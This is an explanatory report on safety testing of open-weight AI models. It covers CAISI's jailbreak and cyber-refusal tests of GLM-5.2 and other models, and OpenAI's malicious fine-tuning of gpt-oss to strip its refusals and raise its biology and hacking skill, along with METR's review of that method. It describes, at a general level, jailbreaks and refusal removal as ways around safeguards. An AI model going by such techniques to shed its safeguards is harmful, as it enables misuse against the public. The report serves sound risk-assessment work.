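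CAISI's results for a newer Chinese model were less one-sided. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's servers. They wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak that worked best on it, and that jailbreak often made its responses less detailed.

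The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model works as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model never refused, in up to 300 turns per task. CAISI concludes that its safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive work when nobody frames the request as malicious. This probably also explains why SaferAI found no refusals in its cyber tests, if those tasks didn't state a criminal purpose.

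This would suit many users whom hosted services refuse. Security researchers seldom say they intend to commit a crime, so GLM-5.2 will probably help them. Competent attackers have no reason to say so either, so the safeguards mostly stop people who reveal their criminal intent.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answer was correct. A high rate therefore indicates that a model is willing to help, though some of its answers may be wrong.

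The American models in this comparison were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, all hosted. CAISI left their filters on but ran GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as someone hosting it privately probably would. This is a fair way to compare a hosted service with a download, but some of the difference in results probably comes from the filters. The comparison also doesn't show whether gpt-oss or a Muse model refuses more than GLM-5.2, because CAISI didn't include them.

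Results for other recent Chinese models are similarly mixed. DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct harmful request in *Security Stress Test*, but even low-skill attackers could get past its safeguards with jailbreaks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. The strongest American models reached 28.5, but the testers had switched off those models' filters to measure ability, so the assessment doesn't compare refusals.

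As downloaded, gpt-oss was therefore probably much harder to misuse through prompts than the DeepSeek models available when it came out. It's less clear how it compares with Chinese models from 2026, some of which refuse openly malicious requests fairly reliably. The language of a request may matter too. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. That finding concerns censorship rather than safety refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that a model behaves the same way in every language.

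All of these comparisons also assume that nobody has altered the model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact and excluded abliterated copies, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they show how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone. The difference between 8% and 94% might mostly disappear if CAISI repeated its DeepSeek comparison with the refusals removed from the open models.

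## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it for harm

Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can train it further, so OpenAI could not judge the danger of the release only from how the finished model answered prompts. Before publishing it, OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the larger model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They then measured what those copies could do.

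### Why tests of the released version mislead

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider such tests useful but object that they cover only the version the developer released.

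On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed its refusals and trained it further, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The 0% shows that the safety training works on an unaltered copy, but it doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

A test of the released version also can't measure skills added later. For these reasons, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats ordinary tests as a lower bound on the worst case and asks developers to consider the whole range of altered versions that other people could make. It describes adversarial fine-tuning tests as necessary before an open release. OpenAI had already committed to something similar, and its gpt-oss model card repeats its long-held view that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a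 malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

Ordinary refusal tests still describe what most people will experience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and highly motivated malicious actors are the greater concern. The security manager with the email filter will probably use gpt-oss as it comes, so its normal refusal rates should indicate how often it will refuse her, but they are of little use for predicting what a would-be poisoner with money and skilled helpers could get out of it.

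There is less agreement about how to find the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. OpenAI had little earlier work to copy, so it had to decide what kind of attacker to imagine and how much effort to put into the attack.

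### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, a good knowledge of machine learning and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning. This attacker can also collect specialised data on harmful subjects and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The description could fit a well-funded criminal group or a small state programme, but is unlikely to fit a lone amateur.

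Wallace and colleagues also assume that the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, since somebody who could do that would gain little from the release. OpenAI says that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumption therefore seems to depend less on the cost of the final run than on expertise and other expenses, such as data and failed experiments.

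OpenAI gave its researchers advantages that few attackers would have. They used the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its hosted reasoning models, and they ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting in both training and testing. They worked only with the larger model, because it is more capable, and started from a nearly finished version of it.

In these tests, OpenAI did not train gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks besides biology and cybersecurity. It judged the model to be far from High capability there and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on many software and research tasks before release, so an attacker would probably gain little from training it further in this area.

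Because publishing the study could help people misuse open-weight models, Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms and did not release the altered models.

### Removing refusals and raising skill

The training had two parts, because an attacker might want either or both. One part removed refusals through an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The result was a helpful-only version, which complies with every request and is used by developers for testing. OpenAI had made similar versions of earlier models, including ChatGPT agent.

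Helpful-only training does not add knowledge, so the researchers trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity to raise their skill in these two dangerous fields. Because they tested the released model, the helpful-only version and the specialised versions separately, their results show roughly how much each change contributed.

In biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had greatly improved earlier models' results in this field. OpenAI also gave it biology questions and material from experts. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human specialists at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added practice at that task. Assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

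To assess absolute risk, the researchers compared these versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. If an altered gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it should also be below High. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from the hosted model with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into innocent parts. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

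To assess marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not maliciously fine-tune these three, so the comparison understates how harmful an attacker could make them.

The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement of o3. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted model from July 2025, as High in biology. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviewed the method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. A model slightly weaker than o3 may therefore still be close to High.

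### What the biology tests measure

No one can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by letting novices try. OpenAI used proxies instead, which are tests of knowledge and skills that such a person would need. Most of them contain nothing openly malicious, so even the released model refused few questions outside Gryphon Free Response. OpenAI used four main benchmarks:

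- **Gryphon Free Response** consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and had a language model grade the answers against detailed marking guides. The approximate expert baseline is 20%.
- **Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting** is a multiple-choice test of what people in the field know but seldom write down. Answering may require having tried a procedure or knowing whom to ask. When OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question, it was right 80% of the time. An individual at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four in five of the experts, scored 63%. The group did better than this strong individual, probably because the experts made different mistakes and the vote cancelled many of them out.
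- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** has 108 questions based on published laboratory procedures, known as protocols. Each question introduces a serious mistake, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI tested 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year's laboratory experience, and their median score was 42%. It also gives a higher baseline of 54%, which the model card presents as the experts' consensus and Wallace and colleagues as the 80th percentile.
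- **TroubleshootingBench** also asks the model to diagnose failed experiments, but uses protocols that are not available online. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

ProtocolQA was especially important to OpenAI's judgement because, as METR notes, it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts. But its protocols are public, so a model may have read the correct version during training and could recognise the error in the test's version by comparison, without understanding why the experiment failed.

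OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench partly to avoid this. It asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write out protocols they had used themselves, listing every step, piece of equipment and reagent. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three short-answer questions for each protocol, each describing what would happen if somebody performed a step wrongly. Many of the mistakes concern physical technique, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample, which published methods may cover only briefly.

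The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. Other experts checked them, and OpenAI kept 52, which made 156 questions. Twelve independent experts then answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI scored the models on the same 52 questions. A score of 36.4% corresponds to about 19 correct answers, so most of these specialists got fewer than two in five right. The test is evidently hard, and it is small enough that each question is worth almost two percentage points.

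### How the altered model did in biology

The table compares the version of gpt-oss trained for biology with the experts, o3 and the Chinese models. The comparisons come from Wallace and colleagues, and some of the expert scores come from OpenAI's model card.

| Benchmark | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
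| Tacit Knowledge | 80% by consensus, 63% at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The altered model was good at answering written questions about biology, including openly dangerous ones, but poor at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. It did worse than the median scientist on ProtocolQA, even though the researchers had trained it for that kind of task. Novices' experiments would presumably fail often, so a model that can't diagnose the failures is much less useful to them. The model also can't process images, such as a photograph of a failed culture.

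OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best model on Tacit Knowledge, whereas Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead, a lead too small to matter much. They tested a nearly finished version and the model card uses the released one, which may explain the difference.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. An attacker less capable than the one OpenAI imagined might therefore get most of the same benefit, because gpt-oss can already browse and removing refusals is the easier part of the work. The million-dollar budget would buy the remaining improvement, which was fairly small in this study.

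The researchers also gave the model more computing time by having it answer each question several times and taking the most common response, a method called consensus. This did not improve results on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, the multiple-choice test. Consensus cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

Wallace and colleagues separately compared gpt-oss with o4-mini and found no sign that filtering biology data out of pre-training had made gpt-oss noticeably weaker in biology.

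### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biotechnology risks, on four more sets of questions. They cover essential knowledge for working with particular pathogens, common molecular biology methods, problems in virology experiments, and expertise that only a few specialists have. The virology test normally includes images, so OpenAI used 101 questions that don't need them. Human experts average only 22% on the original version.

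Across the four tests, the altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on average. It beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 percentage points when R1 could also browse the web. These results are less reassuring than those on OpenAI's own benchmarks, where the altered model scored below o3 on three of four.

Besides question sets, SecureBio gave the model longer design tasks and tasks to carry out as an agent, and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that on this wider range of work the altered gpt-oss was still below o3 in overall reliability and depth, though generally above an unaltered DeepSeek R1. The two findings are compatible because a model can match a stronger one on factual questions and still do worse on a long task that requires using many facts correctly in sequence.

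DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model available when SecureBio began its tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the altered version of gpt-oss. Gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had compared it only with DeepSeek R1. The newer models therefore lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss while OpenAI was still measuring that risk.

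### Training for cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate work that now limits the scale of their operations. These tests don't cover fraudsters who want better phishing messages. Wallace and colleagues mention reports that criminals already use language models for phishing, but phishing messages alone fall far short of OpenAI's definition of High capability.

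The researchers trained gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, a common kind of security competition. The player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or an encrypted file to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Finding the flag proves that the attack worked, so a computer can score attempts automatically, which makes these challenges convenient for reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges that were rated high-school or college level or had no set difficulty. The model worked in an isolated environment with standard security tools and could search the web. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so the researchers blocked websites that carried them and pages that named most of the challenges or contained the flags. They saw no cases of the model using its browser to cheat. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test,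 so that a higher score there would indicate skill rather than memory.

Real attackers often have to move from one machine to another, which self-contained capture-the-flag puzzles don't test. OpenAI therefore also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model had to attack an online shop by exploiting several weaknesses in turn and moving between machines. The researchers had no human scores for either kind of test, but expected a security professional could solve every network and most of the puzzles.

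The training made little difference. On the professional challenges, the cybersecurity version scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and three percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, even though each had 12 tries at a scenario and needed only one success. Wallace and colleagues write that models solved something with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports that none solved any network even with hints.

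Every model scored zero, so all of them lacked something essential for a full attack. The scores don't show whether the altered gpt-oss came closer to success than the original, because a model that completed most of the steps would also have scored zero.

### Why the cyber training helped so little

Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but they were of almost no use in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found information that helped it progress in only 4%.

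Most of the model's failures were also general mistakes that would hurt performance on many kinds of long computer tasks, regardless of hacking knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misjudged how long its tools would run, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Sometimes it guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, and training it on a few hundred puzzles added little to that.

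The researchers tried other methods in case reinforcement learning was the wrong one. They trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by an early relative of o3, and they had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of the methods they tried raised the score by more than four points, and none would have brought it level with o3.

This explanation makes the result less likely to hold for later models. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it was a mediocre agent, OpenAI's restraint about cyber training did not protect anyone, and a better general agent could do much more damage without any special training. Open models have become better agents since August 2025. In a test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 partly succeeded in a simulated attack on a company. That test was different from OpenAI's, so the scores can't be compared, but Kimi K3's performance suggests that the general weaknesses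 Wallace and colleagues described are now less of an obstacle.

### How many tries an attacker would need

An attacker who runs a model on their own machine can give it the same task hundreds of times and keep any result that works. Researchers account for this with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

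That number is surprisingly high if one thinks of each try as an independent throw of the dice. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge each time. It fails with a probability of 0.9, so the chance that it fails k times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself k times. More generally, for a chance of success p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10%, the model would need only 14 tries to pass 75%, since 13 tries give a 74.6% chance and 14 give 77.1%. The 10% is only an example, because Wallace and colleagues don't state the rate they inferred.

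They used a modified formula in which extra tries count for less and less:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If α is below 1, the effective number of tries grows more slowly than the actual number. In the example with p at 10%, α would have to be about 0.44 for 367 tries to count as only 13 independent ones.

Tries are worth less because challenges differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones almost at once, and after that further tries can raise the score only through the hard ones, where each has a tiny chance. Imagine ten challenges. The model has a 49% chance per try on two of them and a 0.3% chance on the other eight. Its average success rate on a single try is still about 10%, but repeated tries now help much less:

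| Number of tries | Solved if every challenge has a 10% chance | Solved if two have 49% and eight have 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 14 | 77% | 23% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 388 | Over 99.9% | 75% |

In the mixed case, the model almost certainly solves both easy challenges within 14 tries, but probably none of the other eight. It needs 388 tries to reach 75%, even though its tries at any one challenge are independent of each other.

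Wallace and colleagues explain α as the correlation between attempts. This also fits the mixed case, because a few failures on a challenge suggest that it is one of the hard ones and that the next attempt will probably fail too. Real attempts may also be correlated because the model repeats the same wrong approach.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) treats pass@k as an average over tasks that each have their own chance of success. The chance of failing a single task in all k tries shrinks exponentially with k, so it soon becomes negligible unless the task's success rate is very small. The average failure rate over all tasks can shrink much more slowly, in proportion to k raised to a negative power. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when enough tasks have success rates close to zero, with the number of such tasks also following a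 power law.

These results are also a reason to be cautious about the figure of 367. Wallace and colleagues call their estimate naive, and they got it by extending a fitted curve well beyond the scores their model had reached. A power-law curve, unlike the one they used, could fit the same early results but imply a much larger number. Either way, "hundreds of tries" is probably a safer reading than 367.

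How much protection this offers depends on whether the attacker can work in private. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can download the code and run hundreds of attempts unnoticed, which takes some computing time. Wallace and colleagues accept that this may be feasible for well-funded groups. Hundreds of failed attacks on a company's live systems would give the defenders many chances to notice, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason not to try.

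Repeated tries also help only someone who can recognise success. A hacker knows when an attack has worked, as a player knows when they have found the flag. Somebody who asks a biology question 300 times may have to test the answers in a laboratory to find out which is right. Choosing the most common answer, which is the consensus method, did not improve results.

### The conclusion and the decision to release

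OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI had trained it for harm with some of its best methods. On marginal risk, OpenAI found that at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology evaluations. It judged that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology, though Wallace and colleagues allow that it may add a small amount of new capability there.

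The evidence for the cybersecurity finding is stronger than for the biology one. In cybersecurity, the altered model stayed behind o3, which was well below High, and both models failed on every simulated network. In biology, the altered model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's questions, and o3 was already near the High threshold. The case that gpt-oss was below High in biology depends heavily on its failure to match experts at troubleshooting.

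Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less sure about biology. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he guessed that gpt-oss had perhaps a 25% chance of fitting OpenAI's definition of High in retrospect, and o3 a 35% chance. If he is right about o3, being weaker than o3 is less of a guarantee than OpenAI's reasoning requires. He roughly estimated that releasing gpt-oss would lead to about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but thought it would reduce deaths over the longer term.

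Malicious fine-tuning was one of several factors in OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say they did not aim to make the final decision about risk, for which OpenAI also considers how attacks might happen and what safeguards are available. In the original abstract, they wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited.

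OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. It decided that its worst-case estimate from the gpt-oss tests also applied to them, because it had made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss without any additional biology or cybersecurity data.

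## What a worst-case test can and cannot establish

OpenAI designed and ran the malicious fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss and interpreted the results, but it asked outside reviewers to criticise the method first. One of them, METR, published an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response.

### METR's review

OpenAI would consider METR's recommendations on the test method only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk, would draw more dangerous capability out of the model or add a test, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should publish it, so its review is evidence about the quality of the method but is not an endorsement of the release.

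METR first saw preliminary results from OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from the fine-tuned o4-mini. After meeting with the reviewers, OpenAI took their recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, about the criteria for High capability, compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential. METR was also least satisfied with OpenAI's answers about those criteria.

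METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR asked for further checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. METR also wanted the model to practise on material more like the test, and OpenAI added procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. Without that practice, the model might have scored low only because it hadn't been trained for the task.

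In three other urgent recommendations, METR asked OpenAI to state what resources it assumed an attacker had, to report refusals separately from failures of ability, and to plot how performance changes with more computing time. OpenAI did all three, though METR credits it with plots for only one evaluation. METR considers its remaining urgent request, for clear criteria for High capability, only partly addressed.

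OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from the partly addressed request, which is marked as not implemented in METR's table. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven, and it left out four of the six additional tests METR proposed. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for the ones it turned down.

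### The unpublished criteria for High capability

OpenAI has not published which scores would show that a model helps novices enough to count as High in biology, or how many expert baselines a model would have to exceed.

Without that rule, outsiders can't tell how close the altered gpt-oss came to a High rating. It beat the experts on only one of the four main biology tests, fell between two expert scores on Tacit Knowledge and did worse than the experts on the other two. If a High model must match experts on all four, gpt-oss was clearly below the threshold, but if two are enough, the answer depends on which expert score OpenAI uses for Tacit Knowledge.

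When METR first asked about the decision, OpenAI described it as "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR accepts that this is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which allows judgement based on all the available evidence. METR asked again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing the criteria before seeing the results, so nobody can adjust them to reach a preferred conclusion.

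The two answers are compatible if OpenAI treats the thresholds as one consideration among several, but then a model could cross a threshold and OpenAI could still judge it to be below High. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds are, why it chose them or how it registered them, so METR could not check whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure.

METR acknowledges that publishing fixed thresholds is difficult in practice because developers keep adding new tests, such as TroubleshootingBench, which was new in this study. It suggests that a developer could update its thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation. METR's reviewers had already signed a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI could presumably have shown them the thresholds without making them public.

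### The direction of the errors

Wallace and colleagues admit that their study may have misjudged gpt-oss in several ways. Some of these errors would overstate the model's danger, which would strengthen a finding of low risk, but others would weaken that finding.

| Feature of the study | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Rival open models received no malicious fine-tuning and mostly lacked the same tools | Gpt-oss looks like a larger addition than it is |
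| OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers | The altered model looks stronger than most attackers could make it |
| The training sets were small and incomplete | The ceiling looks too low |
| The model had only simple tools | The ceiling looks too low |
| Nobody repeated or extended the pre-training | The ceiling looks too low |
| The scores leave out how easily people can run and retrain each model | Gpt-oss may look like a smaller addition than it is |
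| Most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work | Unclear |

OpenAI lacked the capacity to give Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking the same treatment as gpt-oss. It partly compensated by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much browsing could help a rival. The full treatment would probably raise Kimi K2's scores and shrink the altered gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues are more confident that a rival is more capable where it beat gpt-oss even without that treatment.

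The comparison also depends on how far an attacker could improve gpt-oss itself. OpenAI's cybersecurity training set had plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no real zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The model worked with a basic browser or command line. Earlier research had found that agents do better with software that tracks their progress and hands parts of the job to other agents. Gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time badly or dropped a promising approach, so an attacker with such software might improve its results noticeably.

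An attacker could also resume pre-training and put back the documents about biological and chemical hazards that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues think this could bring further gains, because many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning. Their comparison with o4-mini is some evidence against a quick gain, since gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology even though OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half. But reducing general biology data is different from removing the most hazardous documents, and o4-mini may have lacked those documents too.

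These three limits on the attack matter more for absolute risk than for marginal risk. Better tools or data would probably improve the rival models too, so the gap between them and gpt-oss might not change much. But if a stronger attack made gpt-oss more capable, that would weaken the claim that it is below High, especially in biology, where o3 was already close to the threshold.

The scores also don't measure practical differences between models, such as how often they invent facts and how easily people can fine-tune them. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one data-centre processor, while the three Chinese models are bigger. Two models with equal biology scores may therefore differ in cost to an attacker, which partly offsets the advantage gpt-oss had in the comparison. The scores are also noisy, and some confidence intervals are several percentage points wide.

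It is less clear whether the harmless stand-ins make the test overstate or understate the risk. A model could answer written questions well and still be little use to someone with no laboratory skills. But a model's weak troubleshooting would hardly hold back a group that already has an experienced biologist.

### When a well-funded firm retrains the model

OpenAI imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who does all the work after downloading gpt-oss. METR points out that this omits the case where a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

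Suppose the start-up spends $20 million training gpt-oss on laboratory records so that it can help scientists work out why their experiments failed. OpenAI's licence allows the start-up to publish the resulting model. If it does, even with no harmful intent, a would-be poisoner could download a model with far more specialised training than he could afford, and would only need to remove the refusals.

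Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless training in science or security can raise dangerous skills as a by-product, but their experiments cover this only up to the budget they assumed. METR says OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than that.

The start-up could have begun with Kimi K2 or another open model, so such a case could arise even if OpenAI had not published gpt-oss. But the altered gpt-oss fell short of the experts in biology mainly because of troubleshooting, the skill a biology company would most like to improve. OpenAI's reasoning for extending its worst-case result to gpt-oss-safeguard would not cover the start-up's version, which would be trained on new biology data and need its own test.

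### Why a pass expires

OpenAI's result shows what its researchers could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The released weights stay the same, but methods for making the model more capable improve. In 2028 an attacker may have better reinforcement-learning software, better tools for agents and newer models that can write the training data. OpenAI could repeat its test with those methods, but if the result were worse, it couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded.

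For gpt-oss, the danger from newer methods is probably limited. An attacker who has the methods of 2028 will also have that year's open models, which will almost certainly be stronger. OpenAI also found that training gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model hardly improved its hacking. An outdated test result is a bigger problem for a model that remains among the best available, or one that other developers keep building on.

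The standard of comparison has become outdated more quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's most capable released models were still well below High in cybersecurity. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A month later, the system card for GPT-6 Astra described it as OpenAI's first model to reach Critical (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can qualify as Critical either by exploiting unknown flaws on its own or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

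Infocity, a Russian-language technology site, reports that both GPT-6.2 models from November 2026 are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's September card confirms the Critical rating for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but it came out two months before the GPT-6.2 models and can't confirm their ratings.

These hosted models mean that OpenAI could not test its next open model in quite the same way, though they don't make gpt-oss any more dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI could show that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which was below High. Being weaker than a Critical model proves much less, because the weaker model could still be High. OpenAI could keep comparing against o3, but an open model that people would want in late 2026 would probably be stronger than o3. OpenAI would then have to judge the model directly against its thresholds for High, and outsiders would have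 more reason to ask what those thresholds are.

Before releasing an open model derived from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would probably also have to test for AI self-improvement, which it left out of the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Infocity reports that Astra is the company's first public model to reach the High level in self-improvement, so leaving it out again would be harder to justify.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would then need new ways to keep releasing them safely.

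### What Meta has tested

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk rate each frontier model's risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower, usually based on a version without safety measures. A high rating means that deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe such as the spread of biological weapons. Meta may deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and it must also restrict access to the weights. An open release therefore seems possible only for a model that Meta rates as moderate or lower.

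Meta says it assigns these ratings with "maximum elicitation in mind", and tests a model with the tools and supporting software available in the planned deployment. It also considers how people might enhance the model's capabilities. For an open model this ought to include fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can do it. But Meta presumes that a frontier model keeps its rating after minor changes that increase its capabilities, including minor fine-tuning. A similar presumption would have been roughly right in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, but in biology the altered model scored substantially higher on several tests.

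Muse Glimmer falls outside the rules for frontier models because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. For cybersecurity and loss of control, Meta inferred the rating because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same rating. That inference is reasonable for the model as released, but less reliable for a model that other people can train further, because a generally weak model can still become strong in one field.

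Meta tested Muse Glimmer in chemistry and biology, partly with the SecureBio question sets that OpenAI had used for gpt-oss. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, gives the full results. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on virology problems, compared with 48.0% for Kimi K3, and 41.5% on molecular biology, compared with 58.9%. On ProtocolQA it scored 80.2%, close to Kimi K3's 81.9% and higher than Gemma and Qwen, the two models of similar size in the comparison. Meta probably used a different version of ProtocolQA from OpenAI's, which required written answers, so the ProtocolQA scores of Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss can't be compared.

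Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open models, and was therefore "unlikely to materially enable new threats". Its tests of the obstacles real attackers face supported the same rating. In the card, Meta reports no attempt to make the model more dangerous by training it in biology or cybersecurity. Under its framework, Meta usually tests a version of its frontier models without safety training. If it did so here, it covered something like OpenAI's removal of refusals but not OpenAI's further training for skill.

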